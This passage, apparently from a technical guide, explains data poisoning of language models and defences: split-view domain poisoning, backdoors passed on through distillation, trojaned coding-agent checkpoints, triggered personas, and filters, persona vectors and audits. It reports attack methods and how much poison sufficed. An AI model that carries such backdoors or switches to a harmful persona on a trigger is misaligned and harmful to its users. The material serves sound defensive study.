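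All these tools show where data came from and whether it has changed, but they can't show that it is harmless. If the prankster posted the Port Hollis pages before March, the pages will match their hashes. An attacker who takes over the publishing process can also attach a valid signature to malicious content. In June 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with integrity signatures. Signed training datasets have the same weakness.

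Good records of where training data came from are more useful once someone has found a bad example, because the team can then find everything else from the same source, remove it and identify which models trained on it.

### Web pages and public datasets

Some large public datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user has to download the content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten such datasets, most of them collections of captioned images. It showed that an attacker could buy expired domain names on these lists and serve new content to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. This attack is called *split-view poisoning* because the dataset's curator and its later users see different content at the same address.

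At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought an attacker enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because its curators had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of its domains had already expired. The researchers bought several domains from each dataset, served no images from them and counted the requests. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

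If a dataset's curator publishes a hash of each item, users can keep out anything an attacker has changed since then by discarding items that don't match. But this also discards items with harmless changes, such as a picture that a website has resized. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62% of the images still online. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

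Hashes are also useless if no one checks them. Two of the older datasets came with hashes, but the researchers found only one popular download program for each that checked them. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers' warning, but three datasets that appeared later still had none.

A developer can avoid much of this loss by saving a dated copy of the content when someone reviews it. The copy stays the same even if the website changes or disappears. Text is easier to store than images because it takes up far less space, although copyright and privacy rules may still limit what the developer can keep.

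Attackers can also exploit the timing of a snapshot. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of its articles twice a month. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps whatever was on the page at the moment of copying. The program that makes the snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before its turn. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles this way. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no test edits, and they expect that account bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

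In Carlini and colleagues' data, about half of the reversals came within five minutes and 90% within a day. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied trusted editors' corrections, it would therefore remove about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually catch. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also help, because an attacker would no longer know when to edit each one. Given an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24).

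Both methods depend on an editor noticing the bad edit, but data that changes a model's persona may contain nothing that looks wrong. For example, an editor has no reason to remove a remark about liking Wagner, yet such remarks were part of the data that produced the Hitler persona.

General web crawls such as Common Crawl are harder to protect, because they have no trusted editors and no approved original version to compare with. The researchers suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This could work for a caption or a fact, but other sites can't confirm a boastful or flattering manner. The NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now, but a developer of a large general-purpose model could hardly follow that advice.

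Community datasets have known contributors, but a contributor may need very little data to poison a model. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, added three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones for training a robot arm to pick up a Lego brick. The arm never completed the task when the instruction included the trigger word, but otherwise succeeded about 50% of the time, the same as the clean model. The trigger word also lowered the clean model's success rate, to 27.8%, so the poison caused only part of the drop. The experiment covered one robot and one task, but a single volunteer could contribute three recordings unnoticed.

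### Annotators and users

If each paid annotator works from a separate account and signs each submission, the team can trace a bad example to its author. When annotators compare answers, the developer can also give the same pair to three people and follow the majority. Suppose 5% of annotators collude and the developer assigns work at random. The chance that at least two of the three belong to the group is

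3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

In a set of 100,000 comparisons, the group would still control about 725. Voting greatly reduces its influence but may leave it with enough examples for a triggered attack. Voting also doesn't work for written answers, which have a single author, so a second person has to read those.

Users are harder to vet, and in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment a single user's feedback was enough to poison the model. A developer can limit how many votes each account contributes, though someone who opens hundreds of accounts can get around this. The developer can also wait before using feedback from new accounts, and keep each batch separate so that it can be removed later. The NSA and its partners recommend protecting user feedback to the same standard as other training data, and retesting the model each time it is trained on new feedback.

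### Learning from another model

Developers often use distillation, which trains one model, the *student*, to imitate another, the *teacher*. In the older form, the student trains on a fixed set of answers from the teacher. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers, and at each token the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

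In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation can also copy a backdoor. They trained teachers to comply with harmful requests when a trigger word was present, then distilled them into clean students. The students received only prompts, 2% of which contained the trigger, and no harmful answers as training examples. The table gives results for a teacher and student that were both versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

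| Method | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Training on the teacher's written answers | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Fixed answers with the teacher's probabilities | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| The same, with the on-policy loss formula | 53.3% | 16.7% |

Across four pairs of teacher and student models, putting triggers in only 0.5% of prompts gave the backdoor a success rate of 31.7% to 71.7%. The backdoor still spread when the researchers deleted every harmful answer the student wrote during training.

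A simplified example shows how a student can learn a harmful behaviour from harmless answers. The loss at each token is Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)], where *p*(*v*) is the student's probability for option *v* and *q*(*v*) is the teacher's. Suppose the student starts to refuse a harmful request 99% of the time and to comply 1% of the time. If the teacher has the same probabilities when there is no trigger, the loss is zero and nothing changes. If the trigger shifts the teacher to 20% and 80%, the loss is

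0.99 × ln(0.99/0.2) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.8) ≈ 1.54

Training lowers this loss by making the student more likely to comply when the trigger is present, even if the student's own answer was a refusal. Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the student the same teacher probabilities for triggered and untriggered versions of each prompt. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use this exact method, because it requires both versions of each prompt.

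Someone reading the training text may therefore find nothing wrong with it. The developer has to evaluate the teacher as carefully as a model it plans to release, and record which teacher and prompts it used for each student. Getting the prompts from someone other than the teacher's publisher is also safer, because the backdoor spread more strongly when more prompts contained the trigger. Prompts from other sources may still contain it, though, because the researchers chose trigger words that also occur, if rarely, in ordinary text.

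The other payloads in the experiment were a preference for a chosen target, a style of language and wrong labels in a classification task. The style change succeeded 69% to 77% of the time, and the wrong labels succeeded more than 90% of the time. None of these is a whole persona, but Vir and Bhatnagar passed sycophancy between copies of GPT-2 through lists of numbers, so a broad trait can spread through data that doesn't display it. A triggered persona could probably spread in a similar way, though neither experiment tested one.

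### Downloaded checkpoints

Someone who downloads a checkpoint accepts all of its training data, usually without seeing it. A hash and a signature can confirm that the file is the one its publisher released, and a malware scanner can check it for harmful code. But as Microsoft explains, the scanner can't detect a backdoor the model learned in training, because the backdoor isn't that kind of code.

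In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026, *Trained to betray*). Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment with such checkpoints published the same month. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to run a harmful command whenever they came across a trigger while working as coding agents. They then used reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks to restore the ability the models had lost.

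The restored 4-billion-parameter model ran the payload successfully in 96.2% of triggered tests. On one coding benchmark it scored 35.6% and the original model scored 31.0%, so a user choosing between them by that benchmark would have picked the poisoned model. On another, it scored 40.9% and the original scored 42.9%.

This attack used one poisoned example for every two clean tasks, far more than an outside contributor could easily supply. With one for every four, success on unfamiliar code fell to between 32.7% and 63.4%, depending on the model and payload. A checkpoint's publisher controls all of the training and can use as much poison as needed, so the small numbers of poisoned examples in other experiments are a poor guide to how strong a backdoor in a downloaded model might be.

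Even a complete and accurate record of the training data wouldn't rule out a backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a technique called Lazarus that implants one without any retraining. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons is enough, though capable AI agents can spot the unusual edits. The payload is a short command, and a persona would probably be harder to create this way.

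The NSA and its partners advise buyers to ask a model's developer which data it used and to require a certificate that the data contained no known compromised material. The certificate covers only what is known, so an honest developer may sign it without having found the poisoned data. It is still worth having because it identifies who is responsible and may reveal a supplier who kept no records.

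### The team's own staff

An employee who prepares training data can add examples after all the outside checks. Two-person approval makes this harder by requiring a second person to approve each change before the data enters a training run. The rule should also cover changes to filters and data mixtures, because someone who weakens a filter can let in poisoned examples without writing any.

The second person approving a change needs to see the examples or a random sample of them, because approving only a file name and a total gives almost no protection. Even a careful reviewer may accept insecure code or odd medical advice that looks like an honest mistake, and someone who steals both people's logins can approve their own changes. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, describes attacks by IBM's security team on commercial training platforms, including ways to poison models on Microsoft's Azure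 ML and Amazon's SageMaker. Keeping the log on a separate system with different logins makes it harder for one intruder to change the data and hide the evidence.

### Why limits on each source help less than they seem to

A source cap limits how much of a dataset can come from one supplier. If a team collects 100,000 fine-tuning examples and allows no vendor to supply more than 1%, a dishonest vendor can still contribute 1,000. The table applies this limit to amounts of poison that worked in earlier experiments. It is based on the assumption that a triggered attack needs the same number of examples in a larger dataset, which has not been tested for persona attacks.

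| Attack | Amount that worked | Dishonest vendors needed under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered switch to German | 50 to 90 examples | 1 |
| Hitler persona triggered by a format | 90 examples | 1 |
| Triggered evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona | 500 examples | 1 |
| Untriggered misalignment from wrong health advice | 25% of the data | 25 |

The cap seriously hinders the untriggered attack, which depends on the proportion of bad data, but doesn't stop the other three. To keep each vendor below 50 examples, the team would need a cap under 0.05% and more than 2,000 vendors. Few teams could vet that many, and an attacker might pose as several vendors.

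The difference is greater in pretraining. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, even a cap of 0.001% per website allows 100 million tokens from one site. That is 238 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish.

Caps on each supplier's share of the data work better if the team also sets them within each topic and format. Otherwise, a supplier who provides 1% of all examples might provide every example about medicine. Limiting how many examples each new supplier can contribute also helps, because it forces an attacker to open more accounts and gives the team more chances to notice a connection between them.

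### A trial run before admitting a new source

Before accepting a new source, a team can fine-tune two copies of a model, one with the new data and one without, and compare them. This is a good way to find a persona shift that affects every conversation. The comparison should also include questions that resemble the new data in subject and format, because a persona shift may appear only on those questions, as it did with the poisonous fish recipes.

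The trial model shouldn't be much smaller than the final one. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked far less often in their smallest model than in their largest, so a trial on a small model could make a dangerous source look fairly safe. A trial can also miss a backdoor if it runs the model with different software. Syros and colleagues made a version of their backdoor that worked only when the agent had a particular coding tool. It succeeded in 62.8% of triggered tests with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one, but never when they removed the tool or ran the models in a different coding program.

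A trial can justify rejecting a source, but a good result is weak evidence for accepting one, because the two copies will probably give much the same answers if the trigger is an arbitrary phrase.

### What official guidance and the law require

The advice from the NSA and its partners is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA only "encouraged" organisations such as federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025, which is also voluntary and is mainly meant to give developers and security teams common terms. A developer can make such advice binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract.

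Some of the agencies' advice also needs updating. They suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' later results suggest that this does little against a triggered backdoor. The agencies also suggest that an abrupt change in a system's performance is more likely to indicate an attack, while a gradual change is more likely to be natural drift. A triggered persona may cause neither change, because the model's average performance stays the same.

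Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attack, with measures where appropriate to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. It doesn't prescribe hashes, source caps or any other specific method. The requirement applies to systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, and not to every chatbot.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

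### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for real cases of split-view poisoning, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one clear match, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. This result is reassuring about one method in 2022 and 2023, but the search did not cover text that an attacker publishes on an ordinary website.

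People are now openly trying to poison language models. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that spreads false and corrupted material in the hope that future models will learn from it and become unreliable. The movement's intention isn't evidence that it has succeeded. By November 2026, Microsoft had not seen anyone use the neuron-editing method in a real attack, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026).

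One reported case, involving the chatbot Grok, comes closer to a change of persona. Bühler and Schutera cite it as an example of how malicious text spread across the internet can weaken a model's alignment. Their only source is a post on X, which is not enough to confirm that the text was in Grok's training data. A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up such text while answering, even if its training data was not poisoned.

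None of these cases is a confirmed persona shift from deliberate poisoning, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Banerjee, who writes about AI policy, points out that successful sabotage is the kind we are least likely to hear about, because victims don't want to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. If the attack creates a persona that appears only on a trigger, the victim may not know it happened.

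## Screening the data before training

After choosing its sources, a team can search the data for poison. The table lists four kinds of filter, roughly in order of how much computation they need. Counting words takes seconds on a small dataset, while the most computationally demanding filter runs every example through the model the team is about to train.

| Filter | What it looks for | Poison it suits | Poison it tends to miss |
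|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Words that are much more common than in trusted data | Rare trigger words and repeated payloads | Anything written in ordinary words |
| Clustering | Groups of examples that differ from the rest | Poison with a shared format or subject | Poison that is very rare or covers many subjects |
| Language model as judge | Content that fits a description of harm | Openly malicious or dangerous answers | Answers that are harmless one at a time |
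| Projection onto persona vectors | Answers that lean towards a chosen trait | Answers that display a bad character | Traits that nobody chose to measure |

### Counting words

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in the new data and in a trusted reference set. If the two sets are the same size, a word's score is its count in the new data divided by its count in the reference set. Draganov and colleagues gave any word missing from the reference set a count of 1 there, to avoid dividing by zero. In the library's case, "Hollis" might appear 300 times in the new forum pages and never in the old ones, so it would score 300, while "library" would score close to 1.

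This filter is suited to catching attacks that repeat something unusual, such as a rare trigger word or the web address in a malicious command. It also flags harmless text that is new, like the name of a new product, so the team has to choose a threshold. Draganov and colleagues used a public set of requests and answers as their reference, and set the threshold so that the filter flagged 5% of a second public set.

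Poisoned data can teach a model a persona without using unusual words. Adding 500 flattering answers to a set of 100,000 would make words such as "brilliant" slightly more common, but so would adding a batch of film reviews, so the increase alone is not enough to identify poisoning.

### Clustering similar examples

Clustering starts with an embedding model, a small network that turns each example into a list of numbers. Examples with similar wording or meaning get similar lists, so poison that shares a trigger or a format may sit apart from everything else. Draganov and colleagues used four standard methods to look for it:

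- *Activation clustering* divides the examples into groups and treats an unusually small, compact group as suspicious.
- *Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the examples vary most and flags those that lie furthest out along it.
- *SPECTRE* first estimates how ordinary examples vary, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, and then looks for variation that this doesn't explain.
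- *Isolation forest* splits the data at random again and again, and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits.

Spectral signatures work poorly when poison is rare. Suppose a fraction *f* of the examples is poisoned and lies a distance *d* from the rest along some direction. The poison then adds *f*(1 − *f*)*d*² to the variance in that direction. If ordinary examples have a standard deviation of *σ*, the poison contributes as much variance as they do only when

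*d* = *σ* ÷ √(*f*(1 − *f*))

When 10% of the examples are poisoned, this distance is 3.3 standard deviations, which a distinctive format might well reach. With 250 poisoned examples among 52,000, it is over 14 standard deviations. Isolation forest can pick out a single odd example, but most odd examples are not poisoned.

Clustering also doesn't show whether a group is harmful. In a dataset of ordinary conversation, insecure code would form an obvious cluster, but so would good code. Draganov and colleagues give no detection rates for these methods on an overt backdoor, so their results don't show how much clustering adds beyond a word count. Clustering may be more useful for sorting examples into groups that a person or a model can read together.

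### A language model as judge

A judge model reads each example and decides whether it looks like poison. Its success depends heavily on how much information it has about the attack. Draganov and colleagues tested a basic judge, GPT-5.1-mini, that had none. It read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and removed every example in the dataset that matched one. They also tested an informed judge, which received a full description of the attack and its target, and an informed word filter, which used a clean copy of the poisoned dataset as its reference. Real defenders have neither the description nor the clean copy, so the informed results are closer to an upper limit.

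In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of poisoned examples the filter found, and the second is the share of clean examples it flagged.

| Dataset | Version of the filters | Word filter | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt backdoor, with the same odd word in every poisoned example | Basic | 100%, 0% | 100%, 6% |
| Hitler persona | Informed | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes, from the same research as the Hitler persona | Informed | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
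| Clean data | Basic | –, 3.6% | –, 7.8% |

Even the filter that needs the least compute should therefore catch a backdoor that relies on an odd word. The persona results are less reassuring than they look, because the informed judge was told which persona to look for. Draganov and colleagues don't report how the basic judge did on the two persona datasets, which is what a defender would most like to know. Another kind of poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, so a dataset that passes every filter may still be unsafe.

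Screening results also depend on what the judge is asked to detect. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers, such as wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. When trained on the most badly wrong arithmetic, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions over 60% of the time. They also trained models on single false facts about recent events, which became misaligned to varying degrees. When they screened the false-fact data for harmful content, a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2% of any dataset, and the safety classifier Llama Guard at most 2.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

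A judge could look for errors instead of harm. In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each arithmetic answer was, and its ratings agreed closely with those of a larger model. But an error check works best on subjects with settled answers. It would also flag true statements about recent events that the judge hasn't learned about yet, and teaching a model new facts is a common reason for fine-tuning.

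### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones. A judge finds all 250 and has a false alarm rate of 6%, as the basic judge did on the overt backdoor. It will also flag 3,105 of the 51,750 clean examples, so only 250 of its 3,355 flags, or 7.5%, will be correct.

In general, if *f* is the poison fraction, *t* the share of poison that the judge finds and *a* its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right (the judge's *precision*) is

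*ft* ÷ [*ft* + (1 − *f*)*a*]

When poison is rare, a low false alarm rate matters much more than catching the last few percent of poisoned examples. With its false alarm rate of 0.07%, the informed judge would raise about 286 flags on the same dataset, and 87% of them would be correct.

Low precision matters less if the team deletes everything the judge flags, since it loses only 6% of its clean data. However, a judge that looks for harm will probably flag many honest answers about medicine, crime or suicide, and the model may need those to handle such questions well. If the team only deletes the flagged examples, it also won't learn whether anyone attacked it. It could find out by reading them, but reading all 3,355 at one a minute would take 56 hours.

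Some false alarms are useful. According to Draganov and colleagues, the 6% false-alarm rate on the overt backdoor came from examples that lacked the trigger word but were misaligned anyway.

### Reading only a random sample

A team with a very large dataset may have a judge model read only part of it. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the three diluted datasets that gave their models a political loyalty. They drew 100 transcripts at random from each dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each transcript was on a scale from 1 to 5.

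| Poison fraction | Poisoned transcripts expected in 100 | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

In every sample, the judge gave its top rating to two clean transcripts and to roughly a third to a half of the expected number of poisoned ones. Its precision apparently fell because there was less poison to find, not because the judge got worse at finding it. A judge that finds 40% of poisoned transcripts and flags 2% of clean ones would have a precision of about 2% if 0.1% of the transcripts were poisoned.

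These counts are very small. With one correct flag out of three, a 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 6% to 79%. The poison was also fairly easy to recognise, because the assistant in those transcripts encouraged extreme and harmful acts. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation, and at these fractions a sample of 100 will usually contain one.

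At much lower fractions it won't. The chance that a random sample of *n* examples contains any poison is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 3.125% of the training data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned example. The chance falls to 38% if 250 of 52,000 examples are poisoned, and to 0.1% if 1 in 100,000 is. At that lowest fraction, a team would have to read about 300,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. The judge also has to recognise the poison. A judge that recognises 40% of poisoned examples has about a 72% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 100 when 3.125% of the data is poisoned.

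Random samples are a good check on a vendor whose data might be bad throughout, but they offer almost no protection against a rare trigger. Catching a rare trigger requires running a filter on every example.

### How a persona vector is computed

A judge sees only the text. Projection onto a persona vector uses the model's own activations. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed the method in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025). As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, they found each vector by contrasting a model's activations when it had instructions to show a trait and when it had instructions to suppress it. The calculation has three steps:

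1. Choose a trait, such as flattery, and write one set of instructions that asks for it and another that forbids it.
2. Ask the model the same questions under both sets, and record its activations at one layer while it answers.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other.

*v* = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Because the questions are the same, features the answers share, such as subject and language, mostly cancel out. The remaining vector is the direction in which activations move when the model flatters, but it can also include side effects of the instructions. For example, if flattering answers are also longer, part of the vector may reflect length.

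The answers can come from a model other than the one under study. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write answers with and without traits such as overconfidence and formality, ran the answers through Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted the averages in the same way.

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (6, 7) when the model flatters and (3, 3) when it doesn't. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a persona vector of (0.6, 0.8).

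### From a vector to a forecast

To screen an example, the team compares the answer in the training data with the answer that the model would have given anyway. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate the formula from *Persona Vectors*:

projection difference = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the training answer, *y*′ is the model's own answer, and *a* is the activation for a prompt and answer together. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the activation is (7, 6) for the training answer and (5, 2) for the model's own answer, the difference is (2, 4), and the projection difference is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The training answer is more flattering than the model's own answer, so training on it should push the model towards flattery. Averaging the projection difference over all the examples gives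 a forecast for the dataset.

The subtraction matters because a model learns little from answers that it would have given anyway. Leaving out *y*′ makes the calculation faster, since the model doesn't have to write an answer to every prompt, but the score can then be high for data that wouldn't change the model. Kowal and colleagues found that 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the full projection difference and 57 seconds with the shortcut. At those speeds, 52,000 examples would take about two hours with the full version and 49 minutes with the shortcut.

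### How well the forecast holds

According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, *Persona Vectors* reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. It also found that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more evil, which few people would guess from reading the solutions. Measuring such changes is useful, but the correlation concerns movement during training, and a filter has to predict that movement before training starts.

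Su and colleagues ran a related check on Qwen2.5-14B with health questions. Fine-tuning on answers written in an evil persona moved the model much further along the evil vector than fine-tuning on merely wrong advice did, and models that moved further tended to express the trait more strongly. However, they measured the shift by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, so the check confirms that the vector tracks the trait but doesn't test whether it can predict the shift before training.

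Kowal and colleagues came closer to testing a filter. They built four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained abnormal opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in maths. They scored every example, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured how evil it was. This made the model substantially less evil in every case.

Projection worked best on the opinions and medical advice, which were similar to the questions in the evilness test. On the maths mistakes, the shortcut sometimes failed completely, and the full projection difference was less reliable than *influence functions*, which use a model's gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Influence functions took about eight times as long as the projection difference, not counting a preparatory step that takes a lot of computation, and they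 normally need a model that has already trained on the data.

The failure may have a mathematical explanation. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is a simplified influence calculation. One of the dropped terms describes how a change learned on one input carries over to another. Leaving it out may do little harm when the training data and test questions are alike, but it could matter a good deal for a persona that spreads from maths to moral questions.

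They also tried the shortcut on a real dataset of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all of the English conversations raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss on a test of conversational ability. A team may therefore be able to filter strictly without losing much performance, at least when the data is as repetitive as this set seems to have been.

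It is harder to use projection to rank datasets by the damage they will do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote two datasets for each of 12 false facts, presenting the same falsehood in different ways. For 11 of the 12 facts, one version caused more misalignment than the other. Both versions scored higher than matching true data on the vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so projection detected the falsehood that the harm-based filters had missed. But the two versions had similar scores on all eight vectors the researchers tried, including evil, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which version was worse.

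The choice of vectors limits what screening can catch. A team that measures evil, flattery and dishonesty might miss data that teaches a model to act like a boastful sea captain, unless the boasts also register as dishonesty.

Averaging can also hide the examples that train a triggered persona. If 500 of a dataset's 100,000 examples are poisoned and have a projection difference of 4.4, while the rest average zero, the average for the whole dataset is only 0.022. The team has to look at the highest individual scores, or at averages within each source and subject.

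Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that changes confined to one context are harder to predict. They studied preference data, using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of persona vectors. They compared preferred and rejected answers to predict which features would become more common after training. Their predictions explained 90% of the variation in broad changes (an R² of 0.9), but 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. They think this is partly because many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. A secret trigger could be just as rare, and the team screening the data wouldn't know which prompts to examine.

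Their method still found a problem in Dolci, a public preference dataset, that ordinary use had not exposed. Some examples in Dolci taught models to comply with unsafe requests, and a model scored lower for safety after training on the dataset.

### Judging examples in groups

A judge that reads one answer at a time has no more reason than a human editor to remove the answers that produce the Hitler persona, because they point to Hitler only in combination.

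A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the evidence builds up. Suppose a dataset has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a hidden Hitler persona, and each of its biographical answers is 20 times as likely if the persona is present as if it is absent. One answer raises the odds to 1 in 50,000, which is still too low to act on. Five independent answers multiply the odds by 20⁵, or 3.2 million, making the persona about three times as likely as not. A judge that reads the five answers separately never combines them, so its estimate stays at 1 in 50,000 for each one.

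Reading in groups only helps if the poisoned examples end up in the same group. The Hitler experiment had 90 poisoned examples among 3,000 ordinary ones, so a random group of 50 would contain one or two. Sorting by format first would put all 90 together, because they shared a formatting instruction. A team can also sort by subject, by embedding cluster, or by source if it has recorded where each example came from. Triggered attacks are somewhat easier to sort for, because the poisoned examples have to share a cue for the model to learn when to change its behaviour, but the team still has to think of the right cue.

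The judge's question also has to change, because "Is this answer harmful?" is no more useful for 50 harmless answers than for one. It would be better to ask what sort of person would give all of these answers, or how they differ from a good assistant's. One openly malicious line is easier to overlook in a long group, so reading in groups should supplement the ordinary judge.

The basic judge in Draganov and colleagues' tests is a partial solution, since it reads a sample of 1,000 examples before choosing its themes. If the 90 Hitler answers were in the original set of 3,090, the sample would include about 29 of them. If they were in a set of 100,000, it would probably include one or none.

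People are not very good at reading a dataset and predicting how it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine learning researchers whole datasets and asked them to predict a side effect of training on each. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model was right 86% of the time on the same 64 datasets.

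Frontier models did much worse on the task in Chen, Lee and colleagues' *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which was to predict whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would measurably increase a particular fault, such as deception or sycophancy. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a case where the fault increased gets a higher forecast than one where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Frontier models that read 100 examples and answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. They may have done worse than in Ye and colleagues' study because recognising a likely side effect is easier than predicting whether it will be large enough to measure.

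A more structured method reached 0.80. An auditor model searched the whole dataset, usually reading 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and wrote a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second step scored how coherently these patterns pushed towards the fault and how broadly they pushed towards general misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined the two scores with how common the fault was in other training runs and how often the target model already showed it. The score for general misbehaviour provided most of the predictive power, as one would expect if narrow data can change a whole persona.

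The auditor's forecasts are good enough to decide which datasets need a closer look, but not to approve one. The experiment measured outcomes with multiple-choice questions about known faults, so it doesn't show whether the auditor would foresee a persona that appears only with a trigger. Using the forecasts to delete individual examples from a public set of conversations reduced misalignment in the multiple-choice test, but the improvement in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 was within the margin of error.

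Vetter and colleagues note that a language model wrote every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. This is some evidence that a team without the resources to read every group in a large fine-tuning dataset should start with questions and answers that a model wrote, especially if they came from an outside supplier.

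## Testing the trained model by questioning it

Screening can miss poisoned examples, and someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to screen. In both cases, a defender can still question the model. A *behavioural audit* searches for hidden behaviour using only the model's inputs and outputs, so the simplest version needs only the access an ordinary user has. These audits are difficult because the auditor has to supply the trigger without knowing what it is.

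### The steps of an audit

An audit for a hidden persona can follow five steps:

1. Choose a clean comparison model, ideally the same model before the suspect training, and put every question to both.
2. Ask broad questions that reveal character, such as what the model would wish for or how to make money quickly, and collect many answers to each.
3. Ask the same questions again with cues from each source of training data.
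4. Repeat them in other formats and under other system prompts, and include tasks in which the model works as an agent.
5. Have a judge model score the answers, then read the worst ones in full.

The comparison model matters because judges make mistakes and clean models sometimes give bad answers too. A team that did its own fine-tuning can keep the earlier version for comparison. Someone who downloaded the model may have to compare it with another from the same family, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

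Ordinary safety tests tend to leave out the third step, but the fish-recipe experiment in *Conditional misalignment* shows why it is needed. The model gave some misaligned answers to a user bored on a fishing trip, but none to a user bored on a road trip. Both prompts contain the same request, so the difference must come from the fishing cue. An auditor who asked only the generic questions could have collected thousands of answers and still passed the model.

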